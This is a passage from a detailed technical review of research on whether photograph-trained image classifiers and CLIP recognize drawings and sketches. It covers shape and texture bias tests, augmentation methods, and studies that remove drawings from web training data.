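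| People, after viewing for one second | 23% | 92% |

Baker and colleagues conclude that the network uses local contour features, such as the curve of a hammer's claw, without representing how they fit together. Some of AlexNet's mistakes on ImageNet-Sketch fit this account. In Wang and colleagues' examples, AlexNet called a stethoscope a hook, probably because of the curved tube, and a tricycle a safety pin. It also called an Afghan hound a mop, so drawn fur can mislead a network as well.

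Six silhouettes is a very small sample. The jagged edge adds a misleading cue as well as removing a useful one. VGG-19 often labeled the jagged shapes as poodles or other curly-haired dogs. A smoother distortion might have done less damage. Rearranging the parts also cut the probability of the right label by more than half on average.

### Removing one cue at a time

Tom Burgert and colleagues argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that setting two cues against each other is the wrong test. They object that the texture in the cue-conflict images also covers the background, so it fills more of the picture than the shape does. The texture also includes colour and small pieces of shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

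Their alternative is to weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and see how much accuracy falls. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and altered them in four ways:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares. A cat's face may survive in one square, but its legs may end up above its head.
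- To disrupt local shape, they shuffled a 6 × 6 grid, which also cuts up the face.
- To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each point with nearby points of similar colour. This smooths fur but keeps the edge between the cat and the sofa.
- To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The result for each alteration is the share of the original accuracy that remains:

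R = accuracy on altered photographs / accuracy on original photographs

| Viewer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The finer shuffle hurt the basic ResNet-50 far more than smoothing did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in texture bias. In a separate test on all thousand ImageNet classes, removing local shape hurt recognition more than removing texture did for 88% of the classes. The classes that depended unusually little on local shape included corn, guacamole and zebra.

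The comparison may understate the network's reliance on texture, because the alterations differ in strength. When the researchers measured the effects at nearly the same settings, the filter left about half of the texture, whereas the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A filter that removed four-fifths of the texture might have reduced the network's performance much more, although it would also have blurred the shapes.

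The result also depends on the choice of photographs, because a network that is very confident about a picture can often lose one cue and still answer correctly. Across all thousand classes, smoothing left an average of 62% of the original accuracy, so texture matters more on ordinary photographs than one would conclude from the 80% figure. The finer shuffle left 24%.

Shuffling also creates straight seams between the squares. To measure their effect, the researchers drew the seams of an 8 × 8 shuffle over intact photographs. This alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, while the full shuffle reduced it to 7%. The seams therefore account for much of the loss, but moving the squares adds considerably to it. Networks with modern training may do better partly because that training often cuts out or pastes in pieces of pictures, exposing them to similar disruptions.

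### Do the two tests conflict?

The cue-conflict test measures which cue a network follows when two cues indicate different objects, while the suppression test measures how well it recognizes objects when one of those cues is weak. A network can follow texture in the first test and still lose little accuracy in the second when texture is suppressed.

Suppose a network adds up points for each label. In a photograph of a cat, the shape adds 3 points to "cat" and the fur adds 5, while no other label has more than 2. If the fur is removed, "cat" still wins 3 to 2, so the network does not rely on texture. If elephant skin replaces the fur, "elephant" wins 5 to 3, so the network's shape bias is zero.

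This example doesn't explain why shuffling did so much harm. Each square of a shuffled photograph keeps its texture, so a network that needed only texture should have done well. The two groups do disagree here, but partly over what to call texture. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a pattern whose statistics are the same throughout the picture, and for manufactured objects such as bottles they used photographs of many copies side by side. They therefore count the answer "bottle" as following texture, even if the network recognized the shape of one small bottle.

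Both sets of results suggest that these networks depend heavily on patterns that cover only a small part of the object, such as fur or the rounded tip of an ear against a sofa. A line drawing, even an exact tracing, removes the fur and turns the boundary of the ear into a thin black stripe. This would explain why VGG-19 could recognize many silhouettes but hardly any of their outlines.

We can't infer ResNet-50's accuracy on drawings from the 80% it kept after smoothing, because a smoothed photograph still has shading, coloured regions and ordinary edges, and a line drawing has none of these.

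### The same pieces in a different order

Neither test shows clearly whether a network can use the arrangement of an object's parts. People kept 97% of their accuracy on the 3 × 3 shuffle, so the large squares must often contain enough to identify the object regardless of how they are arranged.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested arrangement more directly in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A model gets credit only if it names both pictures correctly. Random guessing among the nine categories would do this about 1% of the time.

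Two models with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet had very different scores. One, trained on labelled photographs, correctly named both pictures in 23.6% of pairs, while SigLIP, a CLIP-like model, did so in 77.8%. Shape bias correlated only moderately with the score (0.64), and methods that raise shape bias hardly improved the score.

Doshi and colleagues also tested how DINOv2 combined the parts. Its middle layers normally compare every small patch of the picture with every other. The score dropped sharply when the researchers let each patch use only its close neighbours, but barely changed when they blocked the close neighbours, leaving only the distant patches. For this model, at least, recognizing the arrangement depended on comparing distant parts.

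The photograph-trained model may also have scored low because the pictures are paintings. The researchers had asked the generator for a simple black paint texture on a grey background, and a network might fail on the painted wolf because of the paint, however well it handles arrangement. Photographic anagrams would separate the two causes better.

### Where drawings and photographs part ways

All these tests mainly examine the network's answers. *From photos to sketches* (Singer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2022) also examined its responses layer by layer. The study used 42 objects, half natural and half manufactured, each shown as a photograph without a background, a detailed line drawing and a sketch. As in Singer's later brain study, an artist kept the contours accurate in the drawings and distorted them in the sketches.

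The network was VGG-16, trained on ImageNet. For comparison, 480 people viewed the pictures online and typed a one-word name for each. A different group of people saw each kind of picture.

| | Photographs | Drawings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 96% | 90% |
| VGG-16 | 79% | 14% | 2% |

VGG-16 recognized 33 photographs, six drawings and one sketch. The scoring was lenient, since any breed of dog counted as "dog".

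To compare its responses, Singer and colleagues calculated how differently each layer responded to every pair of objects:

d = 1 − r

Here r is the correlation between the layer's responses to the two objects. With 42 objects there are 861 pairs, so each layer has a list of 861 differences for photographs, another for drawings and another for sketches. If a layer responds similarly to a photographed dog and cat but differently to a photographed hammer, and does the same for drawings, those two lists will match.

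VGG-16 has five blocks of filters, each ending in a pooling layer that shrinks the block's output, followed by three layers that combine that output into an answer. The match between photographs and drawings improved up to the fourth pooling layer, then fell sharply. The match between photographs and sketches rose and fell in the same way but was weaker, and it was close to zero just before the final layer. Drawings and sketches continued to match each other in the later layers.

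The researchers ran the same analysis on a VGG-16 with random weights. The match between photographs and drawings also improved through this network's early and middle layers, so part of the improvement comes from the network's design. Training on photographs strengthened the match somewhat in those layers. But the match did not drop in the late layers of the untrained network, so training must have caused the drop in the trained one.

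### Information that the network does not use

Singer and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer's responses to tell natural objects from manufactured ones. In the later layers it did better than chance for drawings and sketches as well as for photographs, so those layers were not responding to every drawing in the same way, as "something white with black lines". The network's responses also partly matched people's judgements of which objects were similar, even for sketches that it could not name.

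A classifier trained on the late layers' responses to photographs did no better than chance on drawings or sketches, but one trained on their responses to drawings worked on sketches. The late layers therefore kept some information about drawn objects, but in a different form from that used for photographs. In contrast, a classifier trained on human brain responses to one kind of picture also worked on the others.

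In the last experiment, Singer and colleagues tested whether the late layers could learn to use the earlier layers' output. They froze everything up to the fourth pooling layer and retrained the rest on the roughly 51,000 pictures in ImageNet-Sketch.

| | Photographs | Drawings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 79% | 14% | 2% |
| After retraining | 86% | 79% | 21% |

Accuracy on drawings rose to the level it had reached on photographs. The middle layers, which had been trained only on photographs, must already have contained most of the information the network needed to recognize a detailed drawing.

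A network may contain information about shape that other cues overshadow, a general difficulty that Baker and colleagues call the "latency problem". Their tests with outlines show that VGG-19 did not use this information in its answers, but its middle layers may still have contained it. The repaired VGG-16 doesn't settle whether such networks represent global shape, because it may recognize drawings by local contours too.

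The retrained layers hold more than nine-tenths of VGG-16's weights, so they could have learned new features, and a small adjustment might not have been enough. The gain on Photo-Art-50 is more direct evidence of unused information, because only the final classifier changed there.

Sketches remained difficult. The rise from 2% to 21% amounts to eight more pictures and was not statistically significant. Singer and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-Sketch, which consists mostly of detailed drawings, may have been poor preparation for rough sketches. Alternatively, sketches may require global shape processing that ordinary networks lack, such as grouping lines into whole objects.

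AlexNet has no special mechanism for global shape, so its success on TU-Berlin after fine-tuning favours the first explanation. But it could have learned how people usually draw each object and still be unable to recognize a cat whose proportions are distorted in an unfamiliar way.

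## Can better training on photographs alone fix the failure?

The middle layers of a photograph-trained network contain information about drawings that its answers don't reflect. Different training might teach the network to use that information, even if every training picture starts out as a photograph. Researchers have tried repainting, distorting and blurring the photographs, and penalizing the network for relying on small patches.

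These attempts can work only if networks can learn shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested this in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), using pictures of a large letter built from small copies of another, such as an H made of S's. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the large letter or the small one. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. A letter is a much simpler shape than a cat, but the result suggests that the preference for texture comes mainly from training on ImageNet and that different training could change it.

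### Photographs repainted as art

Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph once, in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. The repainting program runs both pictures through a neural network. For each kind of feature, it adjusts the network's responses to the photograph so that their average and spread match those of its responses to the painting, then converts the adjusted responses back into a picture. MixStyle makes a similar change inside the classifier, without producing a new picture.

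A repainted lemur keeps its outline but may have brushstrokes in place of fur. Because the program picks paintings at random, the brushstrokes don't help a network predict the label. A BagNet limited to squares 9 pixels wide had the right label among its top five for 70.0% of ordinary photographs but only 10.0% of repainted pictures, even after training on repainted pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on the repainted pictures, so a network could still identify most objects from larger patterns.

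Training only on repainted pictures gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 81%, but its top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of picture raised accuracy to 74.6%, and further fine-tuning on ordinary photographs raised it to 76.7%.

Like MixStyle, the repainting leaves proportions almost unchanged, so it prepares a network better for paintings than for free-hand sketches.

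### AugMix and DeepAugment

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, used simpler changes, such as rotating a picture, shifting it sideways or reducing its number of brightness levels. A program applies one to three randomly chosen changes in a row, and does this three times to get three altered copies, x₁, x₂ and x₃. It then blends them with the original photograph x:

x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃)

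The weights w are random and add up to 1, and m is a random number between 0 and 1. Several changes in a row can make a picture unrecognizable. Blending in the original keeps the result close to the photograph.

The network sees the original and two such blends, and training penalizes it for giving them different answers. If p₀, p₁ and p₂ are its probabilities for the three pictures and M is their average, the penalty is:

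JS = [ KL(p₀, M) + KL(p₁, M) + KL(p₂, M) ] / 3

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. If there are only two classes and the network gives "cat" a probability of 90% for the original and 60% for each blend, the penalty is about 0.05. It would be zero if all three probabilities were equal.

DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced alongside ImageNet-R, distorts photographs with other neural networks. One compresses pictures and another sharpens them, so each normally returns a picture much like its input. The researchers damaged these networks at random, for example by setting some weights to zero or reversing their signs, and then passed the ImageNet photographs through them. The pictures came out with odd colours, smears and patterns, but the objects were still recognizable. The researchers then trained the classifier on both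 these pictures and the originals.

### Penalizing small patches

Wang and colleagues left the photographs as they were and changed the training goal. They attached a small extra classifier to an early layer of AlexNet. At each position, it tries to name the object from the features there, which describe only a small patch of the picture. The main network trains to minimize:

L = E(whole picture) − λ · E(single patches)

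E is the error in predicting the label, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra classifier learns to predict the label from individual patches, while the early layer learns features that make those predictions fail. If a patch of fur is enough to identify an Afghan hound, the early layer changes until that patch is less useful. The rest of the network then has to combine information from several parts of the image.

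The method raised AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 12.0% to 13.1%. The new network recognized 1,617 drawings that the old one had missed, but missed 1,098 that the old one had recognized. Its new mistakes included labelling three keyboards, two with missing keys, as crossword puzzles. Versions that applied the penalty to larger patches reached only 12.7%. Combining the original penalty with extra data augmentation gave 14.9%, so the augmentation added more than the penalty had.

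The penalty helped much more on the sketches in PACS, raising accuracy from 54% to 62.6%. But PACS has only seven classes, and the network had also trained on paintings and cartoons.

### Results on ImageNet-R

Hendrycks and colleagues compared several methods on ImageNet-R. The table gives error rates (100% minus accuracy) on renditions and photographs of the same 200 classes, sorted from highest to lowest error on renditions. All rows are for ResNet-50 except the one for the larger network.

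| Training or network | Error, renditions | Error, photographs | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 68.6% | 25.1% | 43.5 |
| Ordinary training | 63.9% | 7.9% | 56.0 |
| Pretraining on about 14 million labelled ImageNet pictures | 62.8% | 7.0% | 55.8 |
| Random speckles | 62.1% | 8.1% | 54.0 |
| AugMix | 58.9% | 7.1% | 51.8 |
| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 58.7% | 6.8% | 51.9 |
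| Style transfer | 58.5% | 8.9% | 49.6 |
| DeepAugment | 57.8% | 7.5% | 50.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.2% | 8.0% | 45.2 |

The adversarially trained network has the smallest gap only because its error rose more on photographs than on renditions. It would rank ahead of the network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix if they were compared by gap, even though it misclassified about 4,600 more of the 30,000 renditions.

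The combined method classified about 3,200 more renditions correctly than ordinary training did, with almost the same error on photographs, so its gain can't come from a general improvement in classification. ResNet-152 is harder to judge because it also did better on photographs. Its odds of a correct answer were about 18% higher than ResNet-50's on photographs and 25% higher on renditions. Much of its gain on renditions may therefore be what any more accurate network would show.

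Training on ten times as many labelled ImageNet pictures reduced the network's error on renditions by only 1.1 points. Altering the existing photographs helped this network much more than adding new ones of the same kind.

Better training also helps larger networks. ResNeXt-101 has more than three times as many weights as ResNet-50, and training it with DeepAugment and AugMix reduced its error on renditions from 57.5% to 47.9%. It still got nearly half of the renditions wrong, compared with 6.1% of the photographs.

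Hendrycks and colleagues take these gains as support for the texture bias explanation, because the successful methods distort texture. But the methods also change colours, contrast and edges, so the table can't show which change caused the gains.

### Is shape bias responsible for the gains?

Hermann and colleagues added some of these changes to ResNet-50's training one after another to separate their effects. Each row of the table includes all the changes above it. The shape bias figures come from the cue-conflict test.

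| Change added | Shape bias | Accuracy, ImageNet photographs | Accuracy, ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Random noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Larger crops | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Changes applied to more pictures | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

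Standard training shows the network random crops of each photograph, sometimes as small as 8% of the image. A crop that small may contain only fur but still have the label "cat", which makes texture a more reliable cue than shape. When Hermann and colleagues raised the minimum to 64%, shape bias rose by 12.6 points.

Distorting the colours produced 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained in accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, although it raised shape bias by only 6.3 points. The last two changes raised shape bias by another 13.5 points without improving accuracy on the sketches. The simplest explanation is that the drawings have no colour, so a network that relies less on colour does better on them.

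Shape bias may still have helped a little with drawings. Over the last two changes, the network's accuracy fell by 2.4 points on photographs but by only 0.4 on ImageNet-Sketch.

In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to raise shape bias without adding variety. They used a program to turn photographs into edge maps, black-and-white pictures showing only the edges. They trained small ResNets on different versions of 20 ImageNet classes, then fine-tuned most of them on their version together with ordinary photographs. They tested each network on 100 cue-conflict images and on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and frost.

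| Training pictures | Answers matching the shape | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 of 100 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 of 100 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 of 100 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 of 100 | 71.8% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 of 100 | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge maps classified images by shape more often than the one trained on repainted photographs, but it did worse on corrupted pictures than the network trained on photographs alone. The most accurate network had a fairly low shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that training on varied styles improves robustness and that higher shape bias is mostly a by-product.

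Their conclusion applies to corrupted photographs, and drawings could be different. A frosty photograph of a cat still shows some fur, so a network that ignores texture misses useful evidence, but a line drawing has no fur to miss. A network trained on edge maps has also practiced on images that resemble traced outlines, which doesn't help with corrupted photographs but might help with drawings.

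In another experiment, Mummadi and colleagues froze all the filters of a photograph-trained network and adjusted only the numbers that scale and shift each feature's responses. Adjusting these numbers on blurred photographs raised accuracy on such photographs from 43.0% to 77.3%. Adjusting them on repainted photographs raised accuracy from 42.0% to 68.0%, and the network chose the shape about twice as often on cue-conflict images. The network must already have had useful features but weighted them too little. This is stronger evidence of unused information than the retraining of VGG-16's late layers, because those layers could have learned new features.

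### Forty-eight versions of one network

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared shape bias and accuracy across 48 ResNet-50 networks. The networks had the same design and no outside training data, so differences between them came from training. Earlier comparisons had often mixed networks of different designs, which can create a correlation that shape bias did not cause.

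The networks with higher shape bias tended to do worse on ordinary photographs. To measure accuracy on renditions, Gavrikov and Keuper averaged the results for ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet. Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias had a moderate positive correlation with this average. Among adversarially trained networks, the average was highest when shape and texture answers were about equally common, and fell as either kind became more common.

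The average may exaggerate the connection for real drawings because it includes Stylized-ImageNet, a set of repainted photographs that directly favours networks that ignore texture. The researchers also found that scores on Stylized-ImageNet were mostly unrelated to scores on other test sets. A correlation for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch alone would be more informative.

Gavrikov and Keuper also tested the networks on photographs filtered to leave only fine detail, which look mostly like grey noise to people. Networks that could recognize some of these photographs tended to do better on renditions, up to a point. The network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix correctly classified filtered photographs that most of the others could not. Its lower error on ImageNet-R therefore doesn't mean that it recognizes pictures the way people do.

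### Does repainting bring art into the training data?

A network trained on Stylized-ImageNet learns from photographs of cats rather than paintings of them, but those photographs have been given the colours and brushwork of tens of thousands of paintings. The paintings in ImageNet-R therefore resemble its training data more than they resemble unaltered photographs. This is a mild form of domain contamination, in which the training data includes images in the test set's style. Some of the 5.4-point gain from style transfer may come from this exposure to painted surfaces.

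Art does not seem necessary for a gain of that size, though. Hendrycks and colleagues made a version of DeepAugment in which the distorting network had random, untrained weights, so it could not have learned anything about art. It still reduced ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R to 57.6%, slightly below the 58.5% for style transfer. Mummadi and colleagues found that repainting photographs in the style of other photographs worked nearly as well as using paintings, although they tested this only on corrupted photographs.

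### Starting with a newborn's eyesight

Researchers still use style transfer. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness* (2025) repaints separate pieces of each picture to train networks that label every part of a scene. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) applies style transfer to computer-generated pictures and reports record results on small sets of corrupted photographs.

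Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, instead imitated how eyesight develops from birth to age 25. The training pictures start out blurry, grey and low in contrast, and gradually become normal. For colour, the program blends a grey copy of each picture with the original:

I(t) = (1 − S(t)) · I_grey + S(t) · I_colour

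Here S(t) is sensitivity to colour at simulated age t, which rises from 0 to 1. To imitate poor contrast vision, the program splits the picture into patterns ranging from broad patches to fine detail and deletes the weakest, removing fewer as the simulated age increases.

On a collection of 1.5 million images, this training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 34% to as much as 90%, but made it somewhat less accurate. A milder version reached 70% and was two points more accurate than ordinary training. In separate tests, reduced contrast alone produced a shape bias of 73%, while blur alone produced only 41%. The training worked less well when the same kinds of degraded images appeared in random order instead of progressing from poor to good vision.

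Lu and colleagues also used IllusionBench, a set of pictures of scenes whose contents together form a hidden shape. Their most shape-biased network identified the hidden shape in 36.2% of the pictures, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained with style transfer. The style-transfer network usually classifies images by shape rather than texture in the cue-conflict test, so its low score suggests that a network can have a high shape bias without being able to recognize shapes in general.

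The hidden shapes are only indirect evidence about drawings. A viewer finds a hidden shape by grouping scattered parts of a scene, but recognizes a free-hand sketch by interpreting its lines and allowing for wrong proportions.

### Photographs redrawn by image generators

Image generators can change an object's form as well as its surface. In a common method, a program adds random noise to a photograph, and the generator removes the noise step by step, guided by a written description. The more noise the program adds, the more of the picture the generator has to redraw, so with a lot of noise a cat may end up with a different pose or proportions.

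Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, compared several such methods on DomainNet. They started with only 20 photographs for each of the 345 classes and tested on all six domains. The last column shows Diff-Mix, the best method on every domain except quickdraw, where another method reached 5.1%.

| Test images | Photographs only | With generated pictures |
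|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 24.5% | 49.7% |
| Clipart | 6.4% | 31.6% |
| Paintings | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Sketches | 2.3% | 24.9% |
| Infographics | 1.6% | 11.0% |
| Quickdraw | 0.8% | 5.0% |

Some of the improvement comes from having more training pictures, since accuracy on photographs doubled. But accuracy on sketches rose elevenfold, so it went from being about a tenth of the accuracy on photographs to being half of it. Accuracy on sketches is still well below the 38.8% that Peng and colleagues' larger network reached after training on all of DomainNet's photographs.

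Li, Shi and colleagues describe the other domains as completely unseen during training. The classifier's training included none of DomainNet's own sketches, but the descriptions given to the image generator, Stable Diffusion, named the domain as well as the object, as in "a sketch image of a cat". Stable Diffusion had learned what such pictures look like from hundreds of millions of captioned images. The classifier therefore learned from photographs and from imitation drawings made by a system trained on far more art than ImageNet contains.

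The results for quickdraw fit this explanation. Li, Shi and colleagues suggest the gain there was small because the game's simple line drawings are very different from the pictures the generator can make.

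## Do web-scale models generalize to drawings, or have they seen enough of them?

CLIP learned from captioned web images. In zero-shot tests, it correctly named 88.9% of the pictures in ImageNet-R and 60.2% of those in ImageNet-Sketch. It may have seen enough varied pictures to learn what a cat looks like in any medium, or it may just have seen many drawings of cats.

### The jump, and an early hint from Instagram

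Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with the best earlier networks. The scores for photographs cover all thousand ImageNet classes, not only ImageNet-R's 200.

| Model | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2, trained partly on unlabelled pictures | 88.3% | 74.7% | 47.6% |
| ResNeXt-101, pretrained on Instagram | 86.4% | 80.0% | 59.1% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2% | 88.9% | 60.2% |

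On sketches, CLIP beat the Instagram network by only 1.1 points, but it did so while scoring ten points lower on photographs, which was new. Radford and colleagues thought the gain on ImageNet-R probably came from "significant amounts of creative content" in CLIP's training data.

Results from a smaller Instagram-trained network that Hendrycks and colleagues tested had already suggested that drawings in the training data help. The network got 24.2% of ImageNet-R wrong, compared with 57.5% for the same design trained only on ImageNet, whereas extra ImageNet photographs had barely helped ResNet-50. But the Instagram collection was also about 70 times larger than ImageNet's set of 14 million pictures, so the improvement may have come from the drawings, the scale or both.

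Newer encoders trained on captions score higher still. Meta's *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports an average of 86.6% on zero-shot tests of ImageNet robustness. That average covers renditions and other kinds of images, so accuracy on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch alone could be well above or below it.

### Captions or pictures?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible reasons for its robustness: the number of training images, the choice of images, the captions, the text prompts used at test time, and contrastive learning, which trains CLIP to match images with their captions.

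Earlier studies had largely ruled out the number of training images as the source of effective robustness. Training on a random subset of a collection lowers accuracy on photographs and shifted test sets together, so effective robustness stays the same.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed a set of pictures with both captions and labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. The text included the class name for 94% of the images. They trained a CLIP-style model on the captions and an ordinary classifier on the labels, and both had far less effective robustness than OpenAI's CLIP. The caption-trained model scored 31.5% on ImageNet, 10.9% on ImageNet-R and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. Starting with OpenAI's trained text network raised this model's accuracy but not its effective robustness.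 *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also found no effective robustness in CLIP models trained on these captions.

In the reverse experiment, Fang and colleagues then removed most of the language from a collection on which CLIP does become more robust. They started with a network trained without text on 14.8 million Flickr images, by matching altered copies of the same picture. They labelled 1.7 million of the images by searching the captions for class names, and fine-tuned the network on those labels. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on the full collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two were about equally robust given their ImageNet accuracy.

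The last two explanations also failed. Changing the prompts could raise effective robustness, but only as much as mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses would. Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet photographs gave little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the choice of training images explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Feuer and colleagues found a larger role for the training method. They trained ordinary classifiers on web images, which they labelled by scanning the captions for class names. On two collections these classifiers were sometimes more robust than CLIP-style models, and on a third they were always less robust. But scanning captions also discards every image whose caption names no class, so part of this difference may come from the choice of images.

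Neither study determined what it is about web images that helps. They include more varied photographs than ImageNet does, and they also include drawings.

### Deleting the near-duplicates

OpenAI's training images are not public, so later researchers worked with LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near-copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly named 35% of the sketches that were least like anything in the collection, and up to 69% of those with near-exact copies.

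That pattern alone doesn't prove that copies help, because a standard drawing of a common object is both easy to recognize and likely to have lookalikes online. The researchers therefore deleted images and retrained CLIP. They measured the similarity s between two pictures with an existing CLIP model, and for each test picture t they applied this rule:

delete x if s(t, x) > max s(t, z)

Here x is a LAION image, and the maximum is over all ImageNet training photographs z. After the deletions, no remaining LAION image was closer to a test picture than the closest ImageNet photograph was. The starting set of about 201 million images combined LAION, without its internal duplicates, and the ImageNet photographs.

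| Images deleted | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| 8.3 million, too close to ImageNet-Sketch | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| 5.7 million, too close to ImageNet-R | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| 12.4 million, too close to any of six test sets | 44.1% | 67.9% |

An ImageNet-trained network that matched CLIP's accuracy on photographs would be expected to classify about 14% of ImageNet-Sketch images correctly. CLIP's advantage was therefore about 36 points, and deleting the images most similar to ImageNet-Sketch from its training data reduced it by only 5 points. Teterwak and colleagues' later results on PACS supported this finding.

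The deletions still left most drawings in place. If the test picture was a sketched dog, the rule removed very similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats, horses and chairs. The researchers acknowledged this and said they could not remove the whole domain without a reliable way to decide which images belonged to it.

### Deleting the drawings

In 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues built a domain classifier, a program that identifies the medium of a picture instead of the object in it. To build it, they labelled example pictures by texture. A picture is natural if its fine surface detail survives, and a rendition if its textures are flat or simplified. Photographs with watermarks and high-quality computer renderings therefore both count as natural. Mixed cases, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible back, count as ambiguous.

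One researcher labelled 19,000 LAION images, at up to 1,000 an hour. When two colleagues relabelled 3,000 of them, the majority label matched the original 93% of the time. The team trained several domain classifiers on 13,000 labelled images and chose one to identify natural images and another to identify renditions. They set both confidence thresholds high enough that 98% of the images accepted in a validation set were classified correctly.

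The classifiers showed that even the most heavily pruned training set in the 2023 experiment still contained at least 11 million clear renditions.

The researchers applied the strict settings to 200 million LAION images and obtained 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition). They set aside the other 127 million. Filtering the test sets in the same way left about half of ImageNet-R and two-thirds of ImageNet-Sketch.

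They then trained small CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The rendition scores in the table are averages over ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the five non-photographic DomainNet domains.

| Training images | Photographs, cleaned tests | Renditions, original tests | Renditions, cleaned tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72% | 21.98% | 17.81% |
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99% | 40.66% | 39.58% |
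| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 38.97% | 40.48% | 40.78% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.58% | 41.46% | 42.07% |

On the cleaned renditions, the ratio of the first two models' scores is:

17.81 / 39.58 = 0.45

CLIP kept less than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained no clear ones. The filtered model did slightly better than the random-sample model on photographs, so the filtering had not made it worse in general. Its effective robustness on renditions fell close to that of networks trained on ImageNet, but on unusual photographs it stayed level with other LAION models.

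Mayilvahanan and colleagues also checked whether the few thousand renditions in ImageNet helped networks trained on it. They trained a ResNet-50 on about a million ImageNet images, filtered to keep only natural ones. It scored almost the same as a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, so the renditions seem to make little difference.

### Photographs in the rendition tests

Cleaning the test sets lowered the score of the model trained on LAION-Natural by about four points but changed the other models' scores by little more than one, probably because the original sets contain photographs, which that model had been getting right. If a tenth of a painting test were photographs, a model that correctly named 20% of the paintings and 60% of the photographs would score 24% before cleaning and 20% after.

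The researchers labelled 1,000 images from each test set by hand.

| Test set | Natural | Rendition | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 2.2% | 85.9% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 4.9% | 93.7% | 1.4% |
| DomainNet paintings | 10.1% | 79.5% | 10.4% |
| DomainNet infographics | 13.4% | 72.0% | 14.6% |
| DomainNet quickdraw | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DomainNet photographs | 83.6% | 11.1% | 5.3% |

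At their ordinary settings, the domain classifiers labelled 9.75% of ImageNet-R images natural, a much higher figure than the hand count. Chance variation in a sample of 1,000 can't explain a difference that large, so the classifiers probably mistook some renditions for photographs. The hand count is the better estimate. The labels also depend on texture, so a "natural" image isn't always a photograph. A finely shaded pencil portrait in ImageNet-Sketch, for example, might count as natural.

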